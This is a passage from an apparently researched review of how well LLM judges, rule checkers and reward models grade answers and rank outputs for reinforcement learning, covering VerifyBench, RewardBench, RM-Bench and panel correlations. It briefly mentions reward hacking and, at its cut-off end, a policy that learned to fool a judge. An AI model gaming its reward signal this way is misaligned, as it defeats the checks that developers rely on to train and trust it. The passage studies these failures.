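Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be errors in the human labels. Yan and colleagues print four cases in which a gpt-oss judge disagreed with the annotators. In one, the reference says that a quantity is at least $(\sqrt5+1)/2$, and the answer gives the lower limit as $\sqrt{(3+\sqrt5)/2}$. The judge squared the first number, correctly found the two equal and accepted the answer, but the annotators had marked it wrong. In another, the question gives the colours of several animals and asks for Lily's. The reference is "yellow", and the answer says that yellow is possible but that the text does not state it. The judge rejected this answer, and the annotators' decision to accept it is at least debatable. The annotators could also see the Llama model's provisional labels, which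 may have influenced them. Four selected cases are not enough to estimate the labels' error rate, but they are a reason not to read much into a half-point gap between two judges near the top.

#### A small training experiment

Yan and colleagues also tested whether scorers that do better on the benchmark lead to better training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on about 103,000 mathematics problems, sampling 16 responses per question, and compared five scorers as the source of the reward: math-verify, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b. They then tested the policies on three mathematics benchmarks. Qwen3-4B (92.0% on VerifyBench) and gpt-oss-20b (94.8%) produced clear gains. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy below its starting point.

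That is worse than the theory of random errors predicts. Qwen3-1.7B scored 81.1%, for a $J$ of 0.62, which should slow learning but not reverse it. Its errors may have depended on what the policy wrote, or it may have made more errors on the policy's answers than on the benchmark's. The results appear only as learning curves for five scorers, so they support a rough ordering but not an exact threshold.

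A second experiment gave a similar ordering without reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 64 solutions to each training problem from a mathematics model, kept those that a given scorer accepted, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate them. The trained Llama-3.1-8B did better on three benchmarks when the scorer was gpt-oss-20b than when it was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Answers that divide the judges

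The best judges scored 96%, so Yan and colleagues built a harder set, VerifyBench-Hard. Eighteen open models wrote about 1.45 million answers to questions from the same pool. Five strong judges marked them, and the researchers kept only answers on which the judges split three to two. They sampled 2,000 of these for people to label, this time without showing provisional labels, and kept 1,000 after removing unsuitable items. In one item, the task is to put 19 words in alphabetical order. The answer orders its words correctly but omits "cortex" and "foot", so a judge that only checks the order will miss the error.

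Unlike the original set, this one is unbalanced, with 709 wrong answers out of 1,000. Yan and colleagues attribute the imbalance to a tendency of larger models to accept wrong answers. A scorer that rejects every answer would therefore be 70.9% accurate.

| Scorer | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every answer (calculated) | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Accept every answer (calculated) | 50.0% | 29.1% |
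| math-verify | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |

GPT-4o made 274 errors on the hard set, only 17 fewer than a scorer that rejects every answer. Math-verify made 240, but rules tend to err by rejecting answers, and rejecting is usually right on this set. If math-verify accepted no wrong answers, its 76.0% accuracy would mean that it recognised just 17.5% of the correct ones. Gpt-oss-120b made 121 errors, 58% fewer than the reject-everything scorer, and CompassVerifier-32B, a model trained specifically for this task, did equally well.

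A judge that scores near 70.9% may still be a more useful reward than one that rejects everything. For example, a judge that recognised 90% of the correct answers and 65.5% of the wrong ones would also score 72.6%, but its $J$ would be 0.55. The published scores do not separate false positives from false negatives, so they cannot show whether GPT-4o is closer to this judge or to one that rejects everything.

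The filter also lowers the scores of the five judges used for filtering. On every item, two or three of them were wrong, so their average could hardly exceed 60%. It was 60.6%, presumably because their verdicts varied a little between runs. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B were among the five, so their scores on the hard set are not comparable with those of judges not used for filtering.

### Judges from 2026

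Newer judges have closed much of the remaining gap. In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) ran GPT-5.4-Mini on the same two sets with the benchmark's own prompt, and it scored 96.3% and 90.3%. To combine the judge with rules, they ran it on 5,000 separate examples, grouped its recurring errors, and wrote small pieces of code for the patterns that code could settle. Each piece can accept an answer, reject it or abstain, and the judge decides when every piece abstains. The researchers kept a piece only if it caused no new errors on those examples. With this code and a revised prompt, accuracy on the hard set rose to 92.4%, and the judge handled about a third fewer answers on average across four benchmarks.

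Zhao and colleagues also describe cases that no general rule for equivalence can settle. If the reference is $1+\pi$, the answer 1 + 3.14 is wrong in an exact computation but may be acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded value. Whether the two are equivalent depends on the question and on what its writers intended. Some of the errors that remain at 92% may be disagreements about such conventions.

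Researchers who use a judge to grade their own benchmarks have reported similar accuracy on other material. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, every judge tested agreed with the human labels on more than 96% of 150 answers, and the best, Qwen3.6-Plus, agreed on 97.3%. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), 3,212 annotations by 11 people agreed on average 97.5% of the time with labels from a language model that had seen the reference. The researchers used such labels to train a small classifier that could replace a generative judge and use less compute.

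*Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) reports the most striking of these figures: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B agreed with individual annotators on 95.8% of judgements, while the annotators agreed with each other on 93.7%. But the annotators saw the judge's verdict and had to say whether it was right, which probably raised their agreement with it. All three checks also used whatever answers the benchmark happened to produce, most of which are probably easier to grade than those in VerifyBench-Hard.

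### What rule checkers reject

Math-verify's low score on VerifyBench does not show how much of the fault lies with rules in general and how much with one program's settings. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited rule checkers without human labels. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and tested whether the checker matched each rewritten answer to the original, so any rejection was an error. Other rewrites changed the meaning to test for false acceptances. The audit used 43 kinds of rewrite and produced 307,420 verdicts.

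| Rule checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line | 95.2% | spaces and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Exact, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| math-verify, default setting | 79.9% | spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

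The default setting of math-verify reads LaTeX, a notation for typing formulas, and the other setting reads plain expressions such as "1/2". The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs. Most failures under either setting had trivial causes, such as a full stop or a line break after the answer, which are much easier to fix than gaps in a program's mathematics.

The second checker in the table fails differently. It judged equivalent answers correctly whenever it returned a verdict, but it crashed or ran out of time on 12.7% of them. A training program that counts a missing verdict as zero reward would turn each of these into a false negative. The checker also accepts some wrong answers because it allows a relative error of one part in 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards.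 The error rate averaged over all sizes was 16.0%, which doesn't show this sharp threshold. The flaw resembles the near-miss error that Egashira and colleagues planted, though their tolerance of 10% was a thousand times wider.

These percentages are specific to Xin's mix of rewrites, which differs from a real policy's output in that 40% of the answers end with a stray line break. Without the roughly 2,000 synthetic reference answers, the acceptance rates range from 57.5% to 88.3% and the top two checkers swap places. The effect of settings is more robust than the rates or the ranking, so a rule checker's score is hard to interpret unless the researchers report its configuration.

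Gupta and Joshi conclude that, on real outputs, rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while generative judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. In one study they reviewed, the rules' precision on mathematics was at least 0.99 and their average recall was 0.86 to 0.93. In another, on the benchmark MATH-500, a rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Judges do better than rules on VerifyBench partly because half its questions are multiple choice or ask for free text, which a mathematics checker can do little with.

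### What the reference adds

Yan and colleagues measured how much a reference helps by removing it from the judge's prompt. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, a fivefold increase in its error rate. Eleven of the twelve models tested lost between 5.6 and 19.0 points. The exception, a Llama model with one billion parameters, scored below 50% with or without the reference. Even the best of the reward models designed to work without a reference picked the correct answer in only 78.0% of VerifyBench pairs.

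A reference answer helps only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges still follow the reference when it contradicts what they learned in training. They replaced the reference in factual questions with a different answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and wrote one candidate answer to match the original reference and one to match the replacement. A judge that follows its instructions should accept whichever candidate matches the reference it is given.

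GPT-4o judged answers to a set of science questions correctly 98.5% of the time when it was given the original reference answers. With random replacements, it was right 49.8% of the time, about what it would have scored by rejecting every answer. Many of the errors were rejections of answers that matched the replacement. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Larger models in the same family did no better, and more detailed instructions did not help. But the version of Qwen3-30B that reasons at length before answering fell to 85.2%, while the ordinary version fell to 49.3%. Accuracy barely fell when the replacement agreed with the answer the judge itself would have given.

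The replaced references in this experiment were false, so one could defend the judge for not following them. In training, however, the reference may be right and the judge's stored knowledge wrong or out of date. A judge that overrides the reference then penalises the policy for a correct answer. This is most likely on widely known facts, where Lee and colleagues found the conflict strongest.

#### Solving a problem and judging an answer to it

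Without a reference answer, a judge often picks the wrong answer even on problems it can solve. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on the same problems in two forms, once to solve and once with two candidate answers from which to pick the better. On problems that a model had solved correctly, it still picked the wrong answer 14.9% to 35.2% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. With the true answer in the prompt, all the models reached about 95% accuracy, regardless of how well they could solve the problems. Apparently, the models solved problems less well when their task was to evaluate answers, and often didn't use knowledge they had shown when solving the problems.

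Training can reduce this gap. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge to solve the problem before comparing the candidates, rewarding it with half a point for a correct solution and half a point for a correct verdict. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from about 67% to 72.7%. The gap, as the researchers measured it, shrank by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% when they rewarded only the verdict.

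#### Stronger policies make mistakes that are harder to see

A judge's accuracy also depends on whose answers it is judging. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models from 2024 and 2025 answered problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in natural language, and each model judged all the others' answers without a reference. The judges recognised most correct answers whoever wrote them, but they caught a smaller share of wrong ones as the answering model got stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Its $J$ on Qwen3-32B's mathematics answers therefore could not exceed 0.17, even if it accepted every correct one.

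Zhou and colleagues looked for the reason in the text of the answers. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes. A strong model that misses a case early on tends to reason consistently from there, so its solution still reads well. The comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the result does not simply reflect strong models failing on harder problems.

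On difficult problems, judges made the opposite error and rejected correct answers. They often worked out their own solution and compared the answer with it, so they rejected a correct answer when their own solution was wrong. This happened in 39.1% of a sample of wrong rejections on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that judges in the same study rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest. A larger judge helped with problems of medium difficulty, but on the hardest ones, accuracy in mathematics levelled off at around 65% even for the strongest judges tested.

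If the same holds within a single training run, a fixed judge without references becomes less reliable as the policy improves. This is an inference from comparing different models, and no study in Gupta and Joshi's review tracked the reliability of a judge with references during training. A reference should prevent much of this decline, since a persuasive solution with the wrong final answer still fails to match it.

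### How much a panel of judges can add

Taking a vote among several judges would remove most errors if the judges erred independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, the judges read two sentences and decided, without a reference answer, whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the majority label counted as correct.

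To express how much the judges' errors overlap, Kohli uses a formula from survey sampling:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one vote if they always err on the same items. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the panel counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as no more than 2.6.

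The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, while a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%. On two related datasets and on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two responses, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But identifying the best judge requires labels, and a panel may still beat a judge picked without them. Choosing judges from different companies did not prevent correlated errors, since the three most strongly correlated pairs were all made up of judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

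Some of these shared errors are debatable. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and a model that departs from the majority on those items is not clearly wrong. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Nobody has repeated the measurement for judges that are given a reference answer, and the correlation could be lower or higher for them. VerifyBench-Hard cannot be used to measure it, because the set includes only answers on which the five filtering judges disagreed, which excludes any answer that misled all five.

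## How benchmarks test fine-grained judgement

VerifyBench tests whether a judge can match a final answer to a reference. Much of what a policy generates has no final answer to check this way, and the outputs in a GRPO group often differ only slightly because they come from the same policy and prompt. A judge that rewards such outputs has to detect small differences in quality. Researchers test this by building sets of outputs in which they already know which one is better, then counting how often a judge or scalar reward model identifies it.

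Benchmarks can take their labels from people's preferences, but disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on older preference datasets to between 60% and 70%, according to *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). A researcher can get more reliable labels by choosing a definite flaw, such as a bug or a false statement, and comparing outputs with and without it. It is hard to make the outputs differ only in that flaw, and any other difference could lead a scorer to pick the right output for an unrelated reason.

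### Pairs of outputs

RewardBench, from March 2024, became the most widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model scores each response separately and is right if the better one gets the higher score, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the code section, the worse response is a program with a bug. The "Chat Hard" section includes responses that read well but answer a slightly different request.

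Some pairs in the easier chat section compare responses from GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. These responses differ in far more than correctness, so a scorer that only recognised the style of a strong model would do well. ArmoRM, the best open reward model in the original results, scored 96.9% on this section and 76.8% on Chat Hard.

### Separating substance from style

To remove that shortcut, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) mostly used one model, GPT-4o, to write both responses in *RM-Bench*. For chat, they prompted GPT-4o to put factual errors into good answers, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled many solutions and used answer keys or unit tests to find a correct one and a wrong one. Harmful responses in the safety section came from a different model. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts.

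In one example about Schrödinger's cat, a scalar reward model gave 4.48 to the correct answer, which describes the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the false answer raised its score to 4.66.

RM-Bench measures this effect by presenting each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. It then compares every version of the better response with every version of the worse one, making nine comparisons per prompt.

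| Style of better response | Worse response: short | Worse response: detailed | Worse response: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed, Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

A scorer that ignored content and always preferred the more elaborate response would get 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones. It would have to guess on the normal ones, so its average would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Readers would have to compare its easy and hard scores to see the bias.

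Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best of nearly 40 models in the 2024 results, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard mathematics comparisons it scored 28.4%, so it usually preferred a wrong solution that was more elaborately presented. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the opposite bias, scoring 69.4% on hard comparisons and 57.5% on easy ones. The control for style is imperfect, though. In the chat section, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so a preference for length could affect even the normal comparisons.

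The 2024 results did not include generative judges. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, published a comparison that does:

| Scorer | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | scalar | 90.4% | 67.7% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | scalar | 87.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | judge | 84.2% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | judge | 86.7% | 72.5% |
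| JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B | trained judge | 82.2% | 74.4% |
| RIGHTDIFF-Qwen3-8B | trained judge | 86.1% | 76.1% |

RIGHTDIFF lists the differences between two responses and marks which ones matter before choosing between them. The trained judges do better than the scalar models on RM-Bench but worse on RewardBench, perhaps because high RewardBench scores come partly from recognising style. The comparison cannot show which type of scorer is ahead now, because it leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, a stronger family of scalar models from 2025, and its newest proprietary judge dates from August 2024.

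### One good output among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets one good response against three bad ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. This format alone makes high scores harder to reach. A scorer that prefers the good response to any given bad one 90% of the time would get all three comparisons right 73% of the time (0.9³) if its errors were independent. In practice it would do so somewhat more often, because a good response that the scorer underrates tends to lose to several bad ones at once. The format therefore probably explains part of why leading models score about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

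The 1,865 prompts cover six domains, with a different method of labelling in each:

- **Factuality.** Some bad responses contain natural errors, and others come from models instructed to make subtle mistakes. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree on the labels, which removed about 30% of the items.
- **Precise instruction following.** Each prompt includes a constraint that code can check, such as avoiding the letter "u". The same model wrote all four responses, so differences in general quality matter less.
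- **Mathematics.** A majority vote among model solutions supplied a provisional answer, and the researchers then checked every item.
- **Safety.** GPT-4o applied written criteria for when a model should refuse, and the researchers checked every item.
- **Focus.** Bad responses answer an altered prompt. When the user wants the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one bad response describes the environmental effects.
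- **Ties.** Each question has several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow.

In the Ties set, a scorer has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be wider than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose the scores for the seven colours range from 7 to 8, a spread of 1. If the best wrong answer scores 5.5, the gap is 1.5, which is wide enough. If it scores 6.5, the gap is only 0.5, so the scorer separates the best and worst correct colours by more than it separates the worst correct colour from a wrong answer. In training, such a strong preference among correct answers could teach the policy to give the same colour every time.

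| Scorer | Type | Average | Instructions | Mathematics | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | judge | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | judge | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

A scalar model with 8 billion parameters has the best average, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is 12 points ahead of it in mathematics, where working through the steps presumably helps. Small differences on individual domains mean little. For example, the instruction-following set has only 160 prompts, so a score near 62% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points.

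### Long outputs

Most of these responses run to a few hundred tokens. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) contains responses averaging about 3,000 tokens, in five areas: question answering, writing based on retrieved documents, chat, creative and other writing, and mathematical reasoning. The reasoning section uses pairs of responses, labelled by an automatic check of the answer. Each of the other sections compares one good response with three bad ones. GPT-4o wrote the criteria and graded these responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to confirm that the good one was better than all three bad ones.

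These labels are weaker evidence than a planted error because they record what two other judges thought. Larger proprietary models wrote many of the good responses, and smaller models wrote most of the bad ones. In question answering, the good responses average 1,463 tokens and the bad ones 1,013, so a judge that prefers longer responses would score better. The top scores were nearly equal, at 74.9% for a scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, and 74.6% for GPT-4.1 as a judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in reasoning, with 90.2%, while the best scalar model reached 78.7%.

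Huang and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of whether judges notice small errors in long texts. They generated responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, then inserted false or harmful statements in one copy and matching true or harmless ones at the same places in another. Longer texts received more insertions to keep the proportion of evidence the same. GPT-4o became less accurate as the responses grew longer, and it missed errors in the middle more often than errors at either end. A scalar Skywork model was much less sensitive to length, but it noticed errors near the end more easily than earlier ones. The test included only one model of each type, so the contrast may not hold for others.

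### Why grades so often tie

A judge can read all the responses and select the best, or it can grade each one separately and leave a program to find the highest grade. Huang and colleagues tried both methods with the same judges:

| Judge | Separate grades | Direct selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.1% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8% | 73.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.7% | 69.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.2% | 69.0% |
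| GPT-4o | 41.1% | 60.9% |

(The table omits Claude Opus 4, whose published total for separate grades does not match its scores on the five sections.)

The judges often gave several responses the same grade, and Long-form RewardBench counts any tie between the good response and a bad one as an error. Under this rule, a judge that gives every response an 8 scores 0%. RewardBench 2 gives partial credit for ties, so the same judge would score 25% there. The strict rule explains how Claude 3.7 Sonnet could get only 9.3% on question answering when it graded each response separately, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Malik and colleagues also tried both methods, and their table reports the higher result for each judge.

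Two responses can tie even when the judge's grade probabilities favour one of them. Suppose a judge grades from 1 to 10. It gives response A an 8 with 60% probability and a 9 with 40%, for an average of 8.4. It gives response B an 8 with 60% probability and a 7 with 40%, for an average of 7.6. The most likely grade is 8 for both, so a program that reads only that grade records a tie, although a direct comparison of the responses can still favour A.

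In GRPO, rounding can erase the training signal. If the averages in a group of four are 8.4, 8.1, 7.8 and 7.6, every response gets an 8 and every advantage is zero. Without rounding, the advantages would be +1.40, +0.41, −0.58 and −1.24. Rounding can also separate similar responses and group dissimilar ones. Averages of 8.6, 8.4, 7.8 and 7.6 become grades of 9, 8, 8 and 8, so the second response, almost as good as the first, gets the same negative advantage as the worst. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes a similar argument about five-point scales and uses the probabilities of the grades to recover the lost distinctions.

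A judge can still give many tied grades on a long scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded chat responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs of responses, its grades tied 59.8% of the time. When it compared the responses directly, it declared ties only 3.9% of the time, even though the prompt allowed them. Each response also had a stored quality label. In 3,662 pairs, the grades tied but the labels differed, and direct comparison agreed with the labels on 78.5% of these pairs. Agreement rose from 66.3% when the difference in quality was small to 94.1% when it was large.

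Landesberg's study also shows why a respectable correlation with quality labels can mislead. Across 5,000 prompts with four responses each, GPT-5's grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels, but among responses to the same prompt it was only 0.27. Much of the overall agreement came from recognising which prompts tend to get good responses. GRPO removes that information by subtracting the average reward for each prompt's responses. Using GPT-5's grades to choose one of the four responses achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick.

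A stronger judge also doesn't necessarily give more useful scores. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), the judge Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite evaluated descriptions of situations in a task where the researchers knew the true future reward. Flash was 1.4 points more accurate than Flash-Lite at ranking the descriptions but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring them, because it gave so many of them either 0 or 9. Half the pairs tied when Flash scored them, compared with 2.7% when it ranked them.

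Forced comparisons have the opposite weakness, because they can produce a winner even when two responses hardly differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated the same comparisons with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. On many questions where the models gave the two responses almost equal grades, the preferred response changed between repetitions. This is compatible with Landesberg's result, because a noisy comparison near a tie can still be right more often than not, even though a single verdict deserves little confidence.

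### Ranking several outputs

GRPO uses the reward of every response in a group, but a test with only one good response does not show whether a judge can rank the others. *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces WEval, a writing benchmark that does test this. Each of its 550 tasks has five requirements on content, style, format or length. DeepSeek-R1 wrote one response with all five requirements in the prompt, another with one removed at random, and so on down to a single requirement. The correct ranking places responses written with more requirements higher.

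Ren and colleagues compare a judge's ranking with this one in two main ways. The stricter measure counts only exact matches. The other looks at all ten pairs of the five responses and subtracts the share in the wrong order from the share in the right order. Swapping two neighbours reverses one pair and gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Swapping the best and worst responses reverses seven pairs and gives 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Both mistakes count as complete failures on the strict measure, though the second would do far more damage in training.

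| Ranker | Pair order (×100) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 82.5 | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (judge) | 85.4 | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (judge) | 93.6 | 78.7% |
| Ren and colleagues' 7B model (scalar) | 94.6 | 78.0% |
| Human annotators | 95.7 | 79.4% |

The scalar model that Ren and colleagues trained has an advantage because its training data was also made by removing requirements in the same way. The 72B judge was not trained on such data, yet it came almost as close to the human result. The ranking treated as correct is an assumption, because DeepSeek-R1 may satisfy a requirement it was not given or miss one it was given. This could explain some of the 20.6% of tasks on which people's rankings differed from the assumed one.

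A third published measure, the share of responses in the right position, seems to contain an error. The published figure is 97.9%, but it could be at most 91.8%, because annotators ranked 20.6% of tasks differently and any wrong ranking misplaces at least two of the five responses. The researchers may have calculated the share of pairs in the right order instead, which is close to 97.9%.

Requirements can also vary between users. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Personalized RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model follows an individual user's criteria when the responses are similar in general quality.

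### Whether the verdict is stable

Swapping the order of two responses should not change which one a judge prefers. Researchers therefore often ask the judge twice, once in each order, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared passages by relevance to a search query. Depending on the judge, about 24% to over 45% of pairs produced no consistent winner after the swap. On the remaining pairs, every judge was more than 85% accurate. The judges' stated confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong verdicts, so it did not help identify the errors.

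Other stability tests change the text. Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models from different families, including three generative judges, on RM-Bench data. They changed prompts in five ways, such as adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and responses in five ways, such as substituting synonyms, adding length or translating them into another language. They measured how far a model's confidence in the better response fell, rather than counting reversed verdicts. In a scalar model, this confidence depends on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 1.0 corresponds to 73% confidence and a difference of 0.2 to 55%, so a change of wording can remove most of the difference without changing which response scores higher.

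The effect size for each kind of change is the average fall in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the falls. The audit also tested whether the result could be due to chance. On the chat section, 21 of the 26 models failed the audit. Synonyms and translation did the most harm. For translation, the effect size was 0.55 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.14 and 0.24 for the three generative judges, although three models are too few for a general comparison. The changes had much less effect on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

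A scorer with stable confidence may still judge poorly. Tulu-2-DPO-13B showed no significant loss of confidence under any of the ten changes, but it scored only 63.8% on RM-Bench. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B lost confidence significantly under eight of them and scored 70.1%.

Zang and colleagues then used ten of the reward models to train two policies each, one on clean text and one on text with the changes added. GPT-5 compared the two policies from each model. The more fragile a reward model had been in the audit, the worse its altered-text policy did against its clean-text policy, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The audit and the training used the same RM-Bench chat data, so the relationship may be weaker on new prompts.

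### What a high score predicts

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is in practice. In one experiment, 113 reward models each selected the best of 16 responses from a fixed language model on seven benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their selections. This strongly supports using the benchmark to choose a reward model to score finished outputs.

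Training gave a different picture. The researchers used 17 scalar reward models to train copies of the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. The policy's average over nine benchmarks was 54.1 before training. These five cases show the pattern:

| Reward model built from | RewardBench 2 | Selecting from 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT (deliberately bad) | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
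| Tulu 8B SFT | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very low score predicted a bad policy. But the nine reward models that shared the policy's lineage and training prompts, and scored between 49.8 and 68.7, all produced policies within 1.2 points of one another. The reward model with the highest benchmark score improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues attribute this poor result to the reward model coming from a different lineage than the policy. They found the same pattern with RM-Bench and the original RewardBench. They report the best checkpoint from each run, which could hide later reward hacking. None of the PPO runs used a generative judge, so they did not test how much lineage matters for judges.

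The evidence for the other benchmarks is weaker. Liu and colleagues compared RM-Bench scores with the results of policies trained on four reward models and found a correlation of 0.55, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The correlation for RewardBench was 0.21. Ren and colleagues trained a 7B policy with three of the scorers they had ranked, and the policies' writing scores ranked in the same order as the scorers' WEval results. This is encouraging, but the order of three scorers would match by chance one time in six.

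High scores are also less informative when developers tune their models to a benchmark. On the original RewardBench, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 95.0% and a 70B Llama reward model trained by Malik and colleagues scores 90.2%. On RewardBench 2, the Llama model leads by 76.1% to 72.5%. Malik and colleagues suspect that some developers had fitted their models to the first version. To make this harder, they took about 70% of their prompts from unpublished conversations and checked for overlap with 20 common benchmarks. Those prompts are now public, so developers can tune to them too. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for instance, uses 100 cases from each of five RewardBench 2 domains to develop instructions for its judges and tests them on the rest. The test cases are separate but come from the same source as the development cases. The study also leaves out the Ties set, so its results are not comparable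 with the main leaderboard.

Benchmarks are also limited by saturation, where the top models' scores bunch together. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used AI benchmarks. A saturated benchmark can still identify weak models, but it no longer ranks the strong ones reliably. Parts of RewardBench 2 are close to this point. Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 98.4% on its Focus domain, or about eight errors in 495 prompts. RewardBench 2's researchers checked their method of producing bad responses for that domain but did not check every response, so a few wrong labels could account for many of the remaining errors.

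## Training runs with checkable answers: rules against generative judges

The most direct way to compare rules with judges is to train copies of one policy on rewards from each, then test the trained policies. Several groups did this in 2025, using questions with reference answers. Policies trained with a judge usually scored a few points higher, mainly because rules reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. But in one study, the policy learned to fool a judge that had improved in static tests.

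### Correct answers that rules reject

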